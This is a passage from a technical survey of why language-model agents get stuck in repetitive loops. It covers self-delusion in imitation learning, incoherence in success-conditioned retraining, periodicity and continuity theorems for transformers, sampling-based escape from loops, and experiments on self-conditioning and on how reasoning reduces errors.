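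The small fraction proves little by itself, since a model can answer a new question that resembles familiar ones. The examples are better evidence because they show that some inputs made models of the time fail. Fridman asked what share of the prompts people actually write would cause such failures. LeCun replied that unusual requests form a very long tail, but gave no figure. The argument gives a reason to doubt that training can rule out failure on every input, but it doesn't show how rare failure could become in ordinary use.

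## The argument that a predictor mistakes its own actions for evidence

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires that some setting of the model's parameters reproduce the expert exactly. That is impossible if the expert acted on information that the recordings leave out. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model trained on such recordings will draw false conclusions from its own actions, regardless of its size or how much data it has. They call this self-delusion.

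### The stock trader

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a stock trader. A stock is equally likely to rise or fall, and the trader knows from a private source which it will do. The trader buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so the trader always makes a profit. A model learns from records that show the trades and the profits but not the private information.

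The model correctly learns that the trader buys half the time and that every purchase makes a profit. The trader buys only when the stock is about to rise. But when the model chooses the trades, it buys at random half the time, whether or not the stock is about to rise, so half of its purchases lose money. It still predicts that every purchase will make a profit, because every purchase in its data did.

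### Conditioning and intervening

Let $h$ be the hidden direction of the stock, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. Conditioning on an action means treating it as something observed, which can reveal what the person who chose it knew:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,P(o \mid a, h)$$

A purchase by the trader implies that the stock will rise, so the probability of a profit is $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 1$.

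Intervening, written $do(a)$, means setting the action without knowing $h$. The action then reveals nothing about $h$, which keeps its original probability:

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(o \mid a, h)$$

The probability of a profit is now $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$. According to Ortega and colleagues, an agent should condition on its observations but treat its own actions as interventions. It can then learn from the effects of an action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

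Ordinary next-token training teaches a model to predict from all the text so far as if the same kind of author had written it, without distinguishing the model's own output from other text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so once the name is in the context, the model treats it as probably right. Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an invented dialogue in which a restaurant's chatbot answers that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

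The mismatch matters most when the outcome comes from outside the model. If the model wrote the market's response as well as the trades, it would write "profit" every time, and its text would perfectly imitate the trader's records. An agent can't write the responses itself, because they come from its tools and users.

### When a failure strengthens a wrong guess

Ortega and colleagues also simulate an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model knows all these probabilities but not which machine is best.

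Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. But the expert would be six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it were the best. If the model conditions on its own choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, change by a factor of

$$6 \times \tfrac13 = 2$$

After choosing machine 3 and losing, the model raises its probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 33%, because it counts its own choice as evidence. If it treated the choice as an intervention, it would update only on the loss, which multiplies the odds by one third, and the probability would fall to 8%.

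With greedy decoding, a model that conditions on its own choices would therefore stay with its first machine forever, even if that machine never paid out. This would be a doom loop in the strict sense, even though the model predicts the expert perfectly.

Ortega and colleagues drew the choices at random instead, in three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, the predictor settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it chose the same wrong machine in 19 rounds and won five times. With intervening, it chose the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. These six runs illustrate the effect, but they are too few to show how common it is.

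Clearer feedback would prevent the loop. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would count against machine 3 by a factor of 19, outweighing the factor of six. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little self-delusion when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For an agent, a "file not found" error is strong evidence, while a search that returns nothing useful is much weaker evidence. If the argument is right, loops should be more common when feedback is vague, but neither paper tests this.

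### Why more recordings don't help

In the driving example, the recordings lacked situations in which the car had drifted, but self-delusion can occur even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events. The slot-machine expert sometimes picks a bad machine several times in a row and loses, so those sequences are in the data. The model correctly predicts what the expert would do next, but it errs by applying that prediction to a sequence it produced itself.

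Developers can't easily fix this by letting the model practise on the recordings. If the model picks machine 2 where the expert picked machine 4, the recording doesn't show what machine 2 would have paid. Another recording may begin with machine 2, but a different machine may have been best in that session.

Ortega and colleagues propose having an expert who knows the hidden facts watch the model act. At each step, the model chooses its own action and the expert names the one they would have taken. Training then raises the probability of the expert's action. They prove that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, the model's predictions match those obtained by treating its actions as interventions. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas here even a perfect predictor needs the expert's answers.

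Under extra assumptions, recordings alone can be enough to imitate the expert. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) develops methods that infer the expert's private information from the history of a run and use it for imitation. Hidden causes can also mislead an imitator in other ways. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a gust of wind swings a compass needle to the east and also leads the expert to turn right, so the imitator wrongly learns to turn right when the needle points east.

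### The three-card game

Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its next move as if its later moves would be as poor as those of the average agent in its training data.

In the example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds.

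Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. To make it play well, developers can mark each winning game in the training data with a success token, then put that token at the start of every new game. The model now predicts what a winning player would do. Among the random players, the probabilities of winning with each first card are:

$$P(\text{diamond first and win}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$$

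$$P(\text{heart first and win}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

The probability that a winner began with a diamond is therefore

$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac13$$

The model chooses its first card as if a random player will take over for the rest of the game. That assumption holds for the players in the data, but it makes the model choose the worse card two thirds of the time. A diamond is the better first card because every winner who began with one went on to play two more, so a model that began with a diamond would do the same and be certain to win.

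More games by random players would only confirm the figure of one third. An agent with this problem would avoid plans that need several good steps in a row, which could include the plan that gets it out of a loop, though Douglas and colleagues do not study loops.

### Retraining on successful play

Suppose developers now collect the model's own games, keep the wins and retrain the model on them. Let $p$ be the current probability that the model begins with a diamond. It wins every game that begins with a diamond and half of those that begin with a heart, so the new probability is

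$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac12(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Starting from one third, this gives:

| Stage | Probability of a diamond first | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Model asked to play like a winner | 1/3 | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 75% |
| After two | 2/3 | 83% |
| After three | 4/5 | 90% |
| After four | 8/9 | 94% |

Games that begin with a diamond are won twice as often as games that begin with a heart, so each retraining doubles the odds that the model begins with a diamond rather than a heart. After ten retrainings, it begins with a diamond 99.8% of the time.

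Douglas and colleagues prove that the same procedure leads to optimal play in a wider class of tasks. The proof begins with a task that has only one decision. If action $a$ succeeds with probability $w(a)$, keeping only the successes multiplies its share of the data by $w(a)$ each time. After $k$ rounds, the probability of choosing it is proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,w(a)^k$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is its original probability. The ratio between a worse action and a better one shrinks by the same factor every round, so it approaches zero. In a longer task, the last decision improves in this way first. The decision before it is then followed by nearly optimal play, so it improves too, and the argument works backwards to the first decision.

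Self-delusion is simpler to correct, by training the model on the results of its own trades. When the model chooses the trades, half of its purchases lose money, so it learns that a purchase makes a profit half the time, which is the correct probability for an intervention. The records must include the losses, because a model trained only on successful trades would learn that a purchase always makes a profit. Retraining doesn't give the model the trader's private information, so it still picks the right trade only half the time. But it no longer treats a purchase as proof that the stock will rise, and an agent stuck in a loop may need only that kind of correction to try something else.

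### What the proof requires

The convergence proof assumes a task with fixed rules, finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and success or failure at the end. The starting model must give every action some probability, and each retraining must fit the successful runs exactly. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves convergence for a broader class of tasks, including some with no fixed length and with rewards along the way. It shows that the model reaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting model sometimes takes.

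Convergence can be slow. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) considers two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the model starts by choosing them equally often, one retraining raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. By the formula above, it would need about 230 retrainings to choose the better machine 99% of the time. Russo also proves that an exact retraining step never lowers the success rate.

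In practice, developers collect a limited number of runs. If the model takes the right action once in a million attempts, there is a 99% chance that the action never appears in 10,000 attempts, so retraining cannot reinforce it. Greedy decoding causes the same problem in the three-card game. When the probability of a diamond is one third, greedy decoding always begins with a heart, so none of the collected wins begins with a diamond and the model never learns to play one.

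Developers already use a version of this procedure on language models. As Russo notes, they generate many answers with a model, keep the good ones and train the model on those. But a language model's state is its whole context, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ contexts of just 100 tokens. The proof treats each state separately and assumes that success is possible from it. A real network can apply what it learns in one context to similar ones, but the proof doesn't show how well. The proof shows that training on a model's own actions can fix a failure that more recordings would not, but it gives no guarantee for contexts that the retraining never reaches.

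### Experiments with small models

Douglas and colleagues tested the cure for self-delusion with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. They trained a small transformer on records of experts who knew the whole code. It learned the ten fixed positions but could only guess the other five. Because the experts were never wrong, the transformer was far too confident that its guesses would open the lock.

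The researchers then trained the model on its own games, with failed games marked as failures. Their measure of delusion, which is zero when the model predicts the lock's behaviour correctly, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still didn't know the code, so its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

They tested for incoherence using noughts and crosses. They trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to play like a winner against a random opponent, and twice retrained it on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second.

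The measure of incoherence, which compares the model's ordinary play with its play when asked to win, did not clearly fall. For the first player, it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the theory predicts a fall only in the long run. But without a clear fall, the higher scores are weak evidence that retraining reduced incoherence, since practice against a random opponent could have improved the model's play for other reasons.

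### Related tests on language models

No published experiment since 2025 appears to measure either effect directly in a language-model agent. The nearest test of self-delusion uses question answering. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer, sometimes with advice from an invented second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When there was no advice, seeing the first answer also made Gemma more confident, even though that answer contained no new information.

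Self-delusion would produce this result, but another finding fits the theory less well. Showing the first answer had no significant effect when the researchers said it came from another model of similar size. Ortega and colleagues' argument concerns a model that treats its own text like anyone else's, whereas Gemma gave its own answer special weight. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice also changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, so clear negative feedback might still stop a loop.

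Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. Tsui traces this to fine-tuning data that contain almost no corrections. Further training on 5,306 examples of errors and their corrections reduced the gap by 76%. More recordings can therefore help if they show something the original data lacked. The gap may be smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui moved such mistakes into the user's message, models caught only 4% to 11% of those they had previously missed.

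The test closest to an agent's situation used slot machines. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models a history of random choices in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time, and tended instead to stay with the best option tried so far.

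Schmied and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's habit comes from supervised pretraining. Self-delusion could explain it, but so could plain copying, which also occurs with random strings that contain no information about an expert's knowledge. The habit is much weaker in the larger model, which suggests copying, since size alone should not prevent self-delusion. But the larger model may also make better use of the rewards in its context. Reinforcement learning on the smaller model's own actions halved the habit, from 70% to 35%, when the action had appeared no more than ten times in a row. After many more repeats, the model still chose it unusually often.

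## What theorems about transformers imply about repetition

Self-delusion comes from information that the training data leave out, so a model trained differently might avoid it. Two theorems about transformers hold whatever the training data contain, so they are better candidates for showing that doom loops are built in. One implies that greedy generation with a limited context must eventually repeat itself. The other implies that a small change to a long context barely changes a transformer's output, which could make a long loop hard to interrupt.

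### Why greedy generation must eventually cycle

Greedy decoding alone can't trap a model while its text keeps growing, but every context window has a limit. Suppose that once the window is full, the oldest token drops out whenever the model adds a new one. The number of possible contexts is then finite. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and room for $K$ tokens in the window, it is

$$N = V + V^2 + \dots + V^K$$

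Pakniyat also proves that some context must then recur. Greedy decoding turns each context into exactly one next context. After $N$ steps, the model has gone through $N+1$ contexts, including the initial one, so at least two are identical. From the second of these, the model does what it did from the first, so it repeats everything in between forever.

Pakniyat concludes that repetitive looping under greedy decoding is a direct consequence of a fixed rule acting on finitely many states. The output must eventually repeat, but the argument only guarantees this within as many steps as there are possible contexts, and that bound is far too weak to explain the loops that people observe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible contexts. A model that had written 1,000 tokens a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than $10^{21}$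 tokens.

The cycle can also be very long. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) proves that a transformer can carry out any rule that picks the next token from the last two. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one such rule goes through all 2.5 billion possible pairs before it repeats. Its output is periodic, as the theorem requires, but a reader would not consider it a doom loop.

Real loops are short and start early, so the finite number of contexts can't explain them. If each of the $N$ possible contexts led to another one chosen at random, the first repeat would typically take about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, or roughly $10^{2350}$. Trained models repeat themselves much sooner because they copy earlier text and continue many different contexts in the same way.

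### Short cycles in repeated rewriting

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, March 2026) shows how quickly a trained model can enter a cycle. The researchers asked models to rephrase a sentence, then to rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. Each time, the model saw only the instruction and the latest version. They started with 450 sentences from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, and tested GPT-4o-mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

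With greedy decoding, the models typically settled within a few rounds on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", and Llama-3.1-8B between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins".

Returning to an earlier sentence is acceptable here because the instruction was to preserve the meaning, and a short sentence has few good paraphrases. The experiment still shows that a cycle of two can appear almost at once, even when the number of possible inputs is astronomical. An agent is in a similar position if its harness replaces the history with a brief summary after every step.

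Random sampling delayed the repetition. Over 500 rounds at temperature 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences per chain, depending on the source of the first sentence. Between 66% and 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Switching between prompts or between two models added variety, although some sentences still repeated.

### When random sampling allows an escape

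The periodicity proof does not apply to sampling, because the same context can lead to different tokens. The process becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state determines only the probabilities of the next state. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that such a chain approaches the same long-run distribution from any prompt. The temperature formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can get from any full context to any other by writing it out token by token, and it will eventually leave any loop.

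Their guarantee is as weak in practice as the periodicity bound. It depends on the smallest probability of moving from one full context to another in $K$ steps. Because the probabilities of all $V^K$ destinations add up to 1, the smallest can't exceed $1/V^K$, which is about $10^{-4699}$ in the example above. A toy model with just two tokens and a window of three settled into its long-run distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1, but hadn't done so after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

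With a limited context window, an agent that samples from the full distribution eventually leaves a loop. Once repeats fill the window, each further round gives the model the same contexts, so its chance of escape stops falling. If that chance instead kept halving with every round, the agent might never leave.

But developers often don't sample from the full distribution. A common setting called top-p keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a chosen total probability, such as 90%, and discards the rest. At 90%, a loop's next token is the only one left if its probability is at least 90%. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calls such a position locked. If every position in a loop stays locked, the model can't leave the loop. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p reduces the probability needed to lock a position. At a temperature of 0.7, 82% is enough.

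Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short structured passages up to 200 times in the contexts of eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With top-p at 90%, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten repeats. Without top-p, no passages were locked. These figures show how hard it is for models to leave a loop, but they don't measure how often models enter one, because the researchers supplied the repeated text.

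Escape from a loop can also be possible but too unlikely to matter. If every token in a loop has a probability of 99.99%, the loop lasts for 3,000 tokens 74% of the time. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for structured output such as tables and lists, 360 times per setting, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Under the recommended settings, which use a temperature of 0.6 and discard unlikely tokens, 59 outputs looped until they reached the limit. Sampling at the same temperature without discarding any tokens reduced the number only to 53. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced it to 24.

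A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that would continue a repeat, can let a locked model escape its loop. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty with a fixed maximum only raises the probability a loop token needs to lock the model. With top-p at 90% and a maximum penalty of 2, for example, the model still locks when the loop token's probability is about 98.5%. A penalty that keeps growing guarantees an escape if tokens not yet in the context keep some minimum share of the probability.

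DRY, a repetition penalty that many people use with models on their own computers, grows with the length of the repeated passage, but its count restarts at every new line, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, which are common in tool calls. Chen and Wang added a term that grows with the number of repeats rather than their length. Across five models and 1,800 structured outputs, loops that reached the limit fell from 150 to 0. With either version of the penalty, however, when a user asked for verbatim repetition, models succeeded only about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

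### Stop tokens and outside input

The periodicity proof also assumes that generation never ends. A model normally ends its output by choosing a stop token, and if it does so before any context recurs, the theorem doesn't apply to that output. Top-p can also keep the model from stopping. If the stop token has a probability of 1% at every step, sampling from the full distribution would end the text after 100 tokens on average, but top-p might discard the stop token every time. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that discarding tokens can make a model write forever even if its probabilities guarantee an end. The proof concerns recurrent networks, an older design, but top-p can discard a transformer's stop token in the same way.

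The theorem applies even less well to agents because they receive new text from outside. Pakniyat describes a tool result as a jump in the context, and the periodicity proof covers only the text that the model writes between jumps. A new search result or a changed file can therefore take the agent out of a cycle.

The proof also applies if the environment doesn't change either, with the context and the environment together as the state. Suppose an agent runs a command that needs a missing file. The command changes nothing and returns the same error each time. If the harness and the environment both follow fixed rules and have finitely many states, the system must eventually cycle under greedy decoding. A new timestamp in each error message delays the cycle by making each context different.

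Even in a frozen environment, an agent may still escape a loop after the first few repeats. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2024) proves that at temperature zero, with a context window of $K$ tokens, a cycle of $c$ tokens continues forever if and only if it has already lasted for $K + c$ tokens. The first $K$ tokens push all earlier text out of the window, and after $c$ more the window contains exactly the same text as it did $c$ tokens before. While some of the earlier text remains, the model may still do something different as that text drops out. With a window of 200,000 tokens, an agent would have to repeat a 40-token call about 5,000 times before escape became impossible. A step limit or compaction would usually end the loop first.

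The harness can cause an exact repeat much sooner by restoring an earlier context, as happened when Gumaan deleted each failed step. The same periodicity argument applies on a small scale, without requiring a full window or an astronomical number of steps.

Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer whose harness summarises old text has only a fixed amount of memory, however long it runs, so it can't keep track of an unlimited number of failed attempts. If the harness also lets the model read and write an unlimited external memory, the system can in principle carry out any computation. Such an agent need never return to an earlier state, because it could number its attempts in a file. But it could still make the same useless call under a new number each time.

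### Why a small change may have little effect

In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues study what happens in transformers with bounded positional encoding when almost all of a long context stays the same. A positional encoding is a set of numbers that represent each token's position, and it is bounded if those numbers stay within fixed limits at any context length. The widely used rotary encoding is bounded.

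Take two contexts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the same length that end in the same token. Let $d(\alpha,\beta)$ be the share of positions at which they differ, and let $T_v(\alpha)$ be the probability the model gives to token $v$ after $\alpha$. The continuity theorem states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$, the same for all lengths, such that

$$d(\alpha,\beta) \le \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad |T_v(\alpha) - T_v(\beta)| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } v$$

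The proof follows from how attention averages. At the last position of a context of $n$ tokens, an attention head computes

$$a = \frac{w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

where $x_i$ is the information from token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Because all the inputs stay within fixed limits, every weight lies between two positive constants, $c$ and $C$, at any length. If a share $\delta$ of the tokens changes, their weights add up to at most $\delta n C$, while the total is at least $nc$. The changed tokens therefore receive at most $\delta C/c$ of the attention, which approaches zero as $\delta$ does.

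Because a transformer has several layers, a change can also reach the last position indirectly, through the positions in between. A new first token, for example, can strongly affect the second and third positions, which have little else to attend to. But those early positions are a tiny share of a long context, so after each layer nearly all positions, including the last, remain close to what they were. The same argument then applies to the next layer, and because the number of layers is fixed, the total change at the last position stays small.

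### Patterns that one model can't learn together

Pasten and colleagues say a model eventually learns an infinite sequence if, from some point on, it always gives the correct next token the highest probability, by at least a fixed margin. Continuity implies a property they call isolation, which means that a model that eventually learns one sequence can't also eventually learn another that differs from it infinitely often but in a small enough share of places.

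Suppose a model learns the sequence of all 0s with a margin of 0.3. By continuity, there is some $\delta$ such that changing a share $\delta$ of the context moves each probability by at most 0.1. Now consider a sequence that repeats a long run of 0s followed by a single 1, with the run long enough that 1s make up less than $\delta$ of the sequence. Just before each 1, the context ends in 0 and is nearly all 0s. The margin for 0 is therefore still at least 0.1, and the model wrongly predicts 0 every time. So no such transformer can learn every periodic sequence, however much data it trains on.

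To test continuity, Pasten and colleagues gave models a string of 190 zeros and asked them to complete the sequence. They then flipped some of the zeros to ones at random, in 100 different ways for each number of flips. With one flip, every model still predicted zero in all 100 cases. With nine flips, all but two models did. Flips had the most effect near the end of the string and almost none near the beginning.

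This is weak evidence of a limitation, because even a perfect statistician would predict another zero after 181 zeros and nine ones in random places. The researchers' test with periodic sequences is more informative, because a correct continuation has to include ones. After ten copies of a pattern such as nine zeros and a one, the models could usually continue it if the period was short. Beyond some period length, which varied between models, most kept writing zeros where a one was due. Providing more copies of the pattern raised that length, and two small Gemma models showed no limit in the range tested.

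In a third test, the researchers changed one token in a Python function so that it no longer compiled, and asked models whether it contained a syntax error. Llama-3-8B changed its answer in only 21% of cases. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better, but still had error rates of 20% or more. Continuity could produce this result, but so could an inability to spot the error, and the test can't distinguish between them.

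### Whether repetition can drown out a correction

For an agent, the worrying consequence is that a long run of repeated text could make the model insensitive to a short message added at the end. The theorem requires both contexts to end in the same token, but chat formats usually meet this condition by placing the same marker before each of the model's turns. The share of the context that a correction occupies falls as the loop continues. For a failed call of 40 tokens and a correction of 20, it is:

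| Copies of the failed call | Share taken up by the correction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% |

A model that would have repeated the call by a clear margin without the correction will still repeat it if the correction's share falls below $\delta$. But the theorem gives no value for $\delta$, which could be extremely small. Attention weights are proportional to exponentials of scores, so if scores range from −10 to 10, the largest weight can be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the smallest. The bound on one layer then guarantees that a single changed token gets less than 1% of the attention only if the context is longer than 48 billion tokens. In a shorter context, that token might still decide the output.

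*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a calculation that supports the same conclusion. One relevant token among $n$ needs a score advantage of order $\log n$ to keep a fixed share of the attention. An advantage of about 14 is enough to keep half the attention in a context of a million tokens. A model could learn to give such an advantage to error messages or user instructions.

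The intervention experiments by Duan, Woo and their colleagues also suggest that short corrections often work. But these corrections came early, when they still made up a fair share of the recent text, so the experiments don't show what would happen after hundreds of repeats.

Pasten and colleagues name two ways around their theorem. One is length-scaled attention, which multiplies the model's attention scores by $\log n$ so that the weights no longer have fixed limits. A token that scores 1 higher than all the others then gets $n$ times the weight of each, or about half the total attention at any length. When the researchers made this change to existing models, the models' predictions became much more sensitive to flipped zeros.

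The other way is to let the chain of reasoning grow with the input. A fixed number of steps doesn't help, because it is equivalent to adding a fixed number of layers, which the proof covers. The proof no longer applies if the number of steps increases with the length of the context. When the paper appeared, it was still an open question what transformers with bounded positional encoding can do in that case.

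### What training can still change

A greedily decoded model with a limited context will eventually cycle, however it was trained, if it never stops and receives no new input. But training can affect when the cycle begins and what it contains, and it can teach the model to stop before then. Nor can training make a transformer with bounded positional encoding keep responding to changes in an ever smaller share of an ever longer context. But this continuity doesn't favour repetition over stopping. If training taught a model to give up after 200 identical failures, small changes to that context would be just as unlikely to make it start again.

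The theorems therefore don't prove that agents must fall into short loops on realistic tasks and stay in them despite error messages. Neither theorem refers to a training distribution, so neither supports the idea that unfamiliar input starts loops. They also don't give the rate at which an agent loops, which depends on the probabilities it has learned. Those can change with its size, its training and how much it reasons before acting.

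## How far larger models and longer reasoning reduce the failure

A model can fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, because it plans badly, or because it makes a mistake while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which only the third cause can apply. The model receives the knowledge it needs in a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The user supplies the plan by naming one word each turn, and the model has to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the next word's number is −12, the right answer is 28.

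The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right nearly every time, but the share of runs without a mistake fell quickly. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, it was below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns in both families, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, although neither family had more than four sizes.

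### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in length

Sinha and colleagues turn LeCun's formula around. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the model never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s$ at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete about 69 steps, rising to 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task the model can complete, so an improvement barely visible on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one. LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that long answers are hopeless, but whether they are depends on how fast the error rate falls.

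In the experiment, the error rate rose as the turns went on, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant. Qwen3-32B got the first turn right almost every time, but its accuracy on the running total fell below 50% within 15 turns. That implies an average of about 95% per turn or less, so its per-turn accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. The researchers confirmed the drop by scoring each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

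### Self-conditioning

The decline could have two causes. The context gets longer with every turn, and it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier mistakes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes cause the further drop.

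After a history with no mistakes, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and the largest ones tested without reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. When the researchers planted errors in the history, the accuracy of these models also fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. A larger model is therefore less likely to make a first mistake, but its size doesn't stop the mistakes it does make from lowering its later accuracy.

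Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to predict the most likely continuation should assign a higher probability to wrong sums after a page of wrong sums, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. Exact copying explains much of the repetition of failed tool calls, but it probably explains little of the self-conditioning in this task, because each turn brings a new word and usually a new total.

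Self-conditioning is also broader than a doom loop. A model that keeps getting sums wrong is still progressing through the task, and each answer may be wrong in a different way. But self-conditioning could keep a doom loop going, since a long record of useless actions makes another one likely.

### Reasoning before each answer

Reasoning removed the effect of earlier wrong answers in this task. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether all earlier answers were wrong or all were right.

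Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning rewarded these models for correct results, which may have made them less inclined to continue whatever pattern the context contains. Alternatively, the models may approach each turn afresh because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. A model can ignore its earlier answers in this task because all the words are still in the context and it can add up the numbers again. Reasoning may give less protection to an agent that has overwritten a file, because the agent can't ignore what it did.

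Ordinary models told to reason step by step still lost accuracy as the share of planted errors rose. The planted answers did not match the reasoning that came with them, which could have confused the models, but the effect remained when a program generated matching reasoning. Training therefore probably matters in addition to the extra reasoning text.

When asked to check the running total before each turn, the Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

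Reasoning also lets a model do more in a single turn. In another test, the researchers gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words, although they have 670 billion and about a trillion parameters. Models that reasoned first did far better. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

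| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied error rates count only mistakes that remain in the final answer, so the models may have made others and corrected them. A transformer could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel rather than in order. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which probably require working in order. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and reasoning again made a large difference.

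Longer reasoning has a drawback that doesn't appear in this task. In tests by Duan and colleagues, the models that repeated whole sentences were mainly reasoning models. Reasoning may therefore protect an agent from its mistakes in earlier turns but give it more opportunity to get stuck repeating itself in the current one.

### A shorter history

If mistakes in the context cause further mistakes, removing the earlier ones should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns in the context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model continued without mistakes.

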